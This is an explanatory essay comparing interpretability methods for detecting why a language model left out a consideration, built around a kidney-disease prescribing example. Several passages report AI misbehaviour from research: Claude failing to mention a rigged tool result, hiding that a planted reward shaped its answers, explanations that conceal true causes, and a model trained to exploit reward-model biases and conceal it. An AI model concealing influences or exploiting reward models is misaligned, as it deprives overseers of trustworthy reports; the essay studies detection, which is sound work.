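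Many of the other features failed a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro tried to write text without reasoning that would activate a feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. It found counterexamples for all 248 features tested this way, and the researchers classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was demanding, because the model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features.

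The investigator should therefore distrust a feature label like "checks whether a drug is safe", because the feature might respond only to the words "before prescribing". A quick test is to put those words in a recipe and to reword a real safety check without them.

### Tracing an answer back to its causes

Circuit tracing goes further by estimating how features affect one another and the answer. In Anthropic's attribution graphs, which helped uncover Claude's default refusals, the nodes are active features and the edges are these estimated effects. If Claude halved the dose because of the kidney disease, a graph might contain a path from a kidney feature to the lower dose, whether or not Claude mentioned kidneys. Circuit tracing is most promising for information that a model uses but does not report.

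The graph is less helpful for finding information that is encoded but unused. Researchers usually prune it to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, because the full graph is too large to read. Pruning would remove a kidney feature that had no effect on the choice of drug, and the graph would then look the same as if the model had never encoded the disease. The investigator could search for the feature before pruning, but would again have to know which one to look for.

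By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, of which there can be tens of millions. Sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive, as with the "can't answer" features when Claude invents a fact. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. The equivalent here would be to compare notes with and without kidney disease, but researchers would already need to know that kidney disease was the missing consideration. They could instead search automatically for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. That might reveal a suppressed concern about kidneys, but not one that nothing in the notes had triggered.

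Another limitation was that the original graphs treated attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picked "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph led from the letter B straight to the answer B. It didn't explain why the model had attended to that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

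score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + other terms

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature fᵢ at the position that attends, bⱼ is the activation of feature gⱼ at the position it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The other terms include biases and whatever the features don't reconstruct. For the question about the war, a "correct answer" feature on the 1945 option increased heads' attention to that option. Weakening the feature there and adding it to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

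With this method, the investigator could check whether any feature at the end of the notes matched the kidney features on page 3. A weak match would help explain why a head ignored the line, but attention weights also depend on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the inhibition that matters, so someone has to inspect page 3 by hand.

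In at least one case, a graph helped explain why a model disregarded information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph contained a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result, but a feature for "ends in 91", from an answer Claude had worked out beforehand, had more influence. The researchers knew to look for 492 because they had planted it.

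### Hidden states described in words

Some newer methods translate hidden states into words, which might let the investigator find a problem without guessing it first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, researchers calculate how a small change to the hidden state would change the final-layer states at that position and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ, which they use to turn a hidden state h into scores for words:

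lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to score the next token. The highest-scoring words are those the hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug or search results containing a hidden instruction, the lens produced words that showed the model had detected the bug or the instruction.

These examples involve things that are in the input. The paper's overview of its experiments describes none that required the model to notice something missing. It would be easy to test this with maths problems that lack a premise. The lens might produce "missing" or "unknown", which would be a general signal, or "length", which would identify what is missing. The lens produced "BUT" when researchers prefilled the model's response with words that went against its preferences, which is encouraging because "BUT" signals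 a problem without specifying it.

A list without "kidney" would be weak evidence that the model hadn't encoded the disease. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which may exclude "nephropathy", and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic also reports that the representations the lens reads, called the J-space, aren't involved in most of what a model does. With the J-space blocked, Claude could still recall simple facts and hold a normal conversation, which may be nearly all that recommending a common painkiller requires.

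Activation oracles are language models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on a wide range of tasks so that they could handle unfamiliar questions. An investigator could ask an oracle whether a hidden state contains the information that the patient has kidney disease, but the oracle might answer yes just because kidney disease is plausible in a medical text.

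When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently made things up. An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help much in spotting these inventions, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that, in the oracles' activations, stated confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. The same paper describes earlier work that reduced inventions by sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agreed. But if the question prompts the guess, the samples may agree on something false.

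Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't require researchers to ask a question. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, which led the researchers to faulty training data. They would probably not have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

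The disadvantage is that the descriptions contain many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) split descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders into separate claims and used a language model to check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

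The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that read only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so both findings could be right. Lek and colleagues developed another training method that limited the increase but didn't eliminate unsupported claims.

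The invention rate is hard to interpret when looking for omissions. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it, even if the model had inferred it. In the case of the pregnant woman, a description that mentioned preeclampsia could count as an invention. The most useful claims for finding omissions go beyond the text, and comparing them with the text can't distinguish them from mistakes.

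Descriptions can also leave things out. Hidden states have length 1 in this method, so omitting an independent component of length 0.05 adds only about 0.0025 to the squared error. Training would therefore do little to make the autoencoder mention such a faint trace of kidney disease. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of 50 random positions in its response mentioned this suspicion less often than the response itself did. Even descriptions of positions right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

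### What written reasoning leaves out

The investigator could simply read the model's reasoning. If it never mentions kidneys, however, any of the three explanations could still be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always complied. When they added a line of code to the system prompt that rewarded even numbers, Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Comparing answers with and without that line revealed an influence that the written responses didn't. The behaviour was fragile, so the experiment doesn't show how often Claude conceals such influences in ordinary use.

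As Ye and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt could determine a model's answer while its explanation gave other reasons.

Reasoning that does mention kidneys isn't proof of use either. Ye and colleagues tested written steps by introducing an error into one step and cutting off everything after it. They then measured the change in the margin m between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one:

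NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

The value is the percentage by which the margin falls, so a fall from 4 to 1 gives 75. On a logic benchmark, the average was 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B but −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which still answered 99.0% of the questions correctly. The negative value means that damaging Gemma's reasoning made it favour the correct answer more strongly, so its answers apparently didn't depend on its written reasoning. The measurement combines the effect of the error with the effect of removing the later steps, which may partly explain this odd result.

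The investigator could similarly change "the patient has kidney disease" to "the patient has healthy kidneys" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the dose stayed the same, the sentence probably had little influence on it. This test works only for considerations the model wrote down.

### Inserting, changing and patching

Interventions can establish whether a missing consideration would have mattered, which the other methods only suggest. To test the kidney disease, the investigator puts the line back if the clerk deleted it, or restates it next to the question if it is on page 3.

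Suppose the model gives the dangerous drug a probability of 0.90, and this falls to 0.15 when "The patient has kidney disease" is placed next to the question. Some of the drop could come merely from mentioning kidneys. To measure that part, the investigator can put "The patient has healthy kidneys" in the same place instead. If the probability is then 0.80, mentioning kidneys accounts for 0.10 of the drop and the disease for the other 0.65.

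If insertion changes nothing, the missing fact probably wasn't the main problem. The model may not have learned that the drug harms the kidneys, or may not be using that information. Insertion also works for options the model didn't examine. The investigator could add that paracetamol is available, and compare the effect with that of mentioning an equally familiar but unsuitable drug.

To test whether the model used the line on page 3, which insertion doesn't show, the investigator changes that line to "healthy kidneys". If the answer stays the same, the investigator then probes the states near the answer.

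Patching can show which hidden states carried the information. The investigator runs the model on both versions of the notes and copies one hidden state from the "healthy kidneys" run into the original run. Suppose the model's dose is 50 mg for the original notes and 100 mg for the healthy version. If copying the layer 15 state at the bottom of page 3 raises the dose to 100 mg, that state carried information about the kidneys that the model used. If copying it has no effect, the information may have reached the output through other states.

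A failed removal can also mislead because models compensate. When Kamath and colleagues interfered with some attention heads, heads in later layers seemed to take over their work. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get a clear effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. An investigator who disabled only the heads that attended most to page 3 might wrongly conclude that the line had no influence.

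If the model encodes the kidney disease but does not use it, strengthening the signal along its direction could show whether the model can use it. If the model then chose a different drug, that would suggest that later layers can respond to kidney disease but that the original signal was too weak. The strengthened signal should stay within its normal range, since an extreme value can produce behaviour that never occurs naturally.

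Natural language autoencoders offer another way to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of Claude's hidden states to say that even numbers brought a penalty. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, computed a vector based on the difference, and added it to the model. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. In an earlier test, replacing a planned "rabbit" with "mouse" worked only about half the time. An investigator could edit "kidney disease" to "healthy kidneys" in the same way, but only if the description mentions the disease.

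### Finding the candidates

Nearly all these methods require the investigator to think of the missing concept (here, kidneys) first. They need it to label a probe's training data, notice that a feature is inactive, question an oracle, or choose a line to insert. Non-target attribution also requires inputs that contain the concept. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders can suggest candidates, but recognising what is missing from their output still takes outside knowledge.

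So the investigator needs a good list, which for a painkiller could come from the drug's official warnings, a pharmacist, a hospital checklist or another language model. Resampling the original model can add alternatives that it sometimes recommends. The investigator could also ask the model what information it would need before prescribing, but its reply would be poor evidence of what it had represented earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model draw new inferences from the whole context.

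Testing 40 candidates by insertion takes only 80 runs plus the original, with one version of each candidate that raises a concern and one that rules it out. But if each harmless candidate has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, there will be about two false alarms on average, so the investigator should repeat the promising tests with different wording. Some facts matter only in combination, such as mild kidney disease and a second drug that strains the kidneys. Forty candidates form 780 pairs, so testing combinations soon requires many more runs.

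The list also limits what the investigator can find. If the model's training never covered the rare genetic variant that makes the painkiller dangerous, the same model probably won't list it when asked for candidates. Inserting the variant might not change the answer either, because the model wouldn't have learned what the variant implies. A pharmacist could recognise the problem from the variant's name, but access to the hidden states wouldn't supply that knowledge.

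Planting known omissions would show how well the methods work. Researchers could start with complete notes, have doctors mark the facts that matter, and create examples of each case:

- To keep the kidney disease from being encoded near the answer, block all attention to its line from every later position, in every layer.
- To make it encoded but unused, train a model to give the same recommendation whatever the line contains, and confirm with a probe that the information is still readable.
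- To make it used but unreported, train a model to lower the dose without mentioning kidneys.

Investigators would then examine these examples, mixed with notes with nothing missing, without knowing which were which. The results would show how much to infer when a method doesn't reveal a consideration. Suppose an autoencoder's descriptions mention kidneys for 30% of notes where the model encodes kidney disease and 10% of notes where it doesn't. If the probability that the model encoded the disease was 50% beforehand, a mention of kidneys raises it to 75%, while the absence of a mention lowers it only to 44%.

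In the closest existing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that the systems that score AI responses share 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the motive without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the scoring systems behind them.

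This is good evidence that descriptions in words can reveal something nobody asked about. But the motive was present in the model and affected many of its answers. An omission may leave no comparable trace, so we can't infer from success at this task how often the method would find omissions.

### The methods compared

The table shows what each method would probably return if the kidney disease is recorded on page 3 but missing from the answer. "Restating" means repeating that information next to the question.

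| Method | Never encoded | Encoded but unused | Used but unreported | Must someone think of kidneys first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Chance accuracy | Detects it | Detects it | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | No kidney feature | Kidney feature, unless absorbed or lost | Kidney feature, unless absorbed or lost | Yes, to notice a silent feature |
| Circuit tracing | No kidney feature | Usually none after pruning | Path from kidneys to the dose, if the features capture it | Yes, for inactive features |
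| Jacobian lens | No kidney words | Possibly kidney words | Possibly kidney words | Only to notice missing words |
| Activation oracle | "No", or a false "yes" | "Yes", but perhaps a guess | "Yes", but perhaps a guess | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | No mention, or an invented one | Possibly a mention | Possibly a mention | Only to notice a missing mention |
| Written reasoning | No mention | No mention, or one without effect | No mention | Yes, to notice the gap |
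| Restating the disease | Drug changes if the model knows the risk | Drug may change | Often little further change | Yes |
| Changing the line on page 3 | No change | No change | Drug or dose changes | Yes |
| Patching hidden states | No change near the answer | No change | Drug or dose changes at the right place | Yes |
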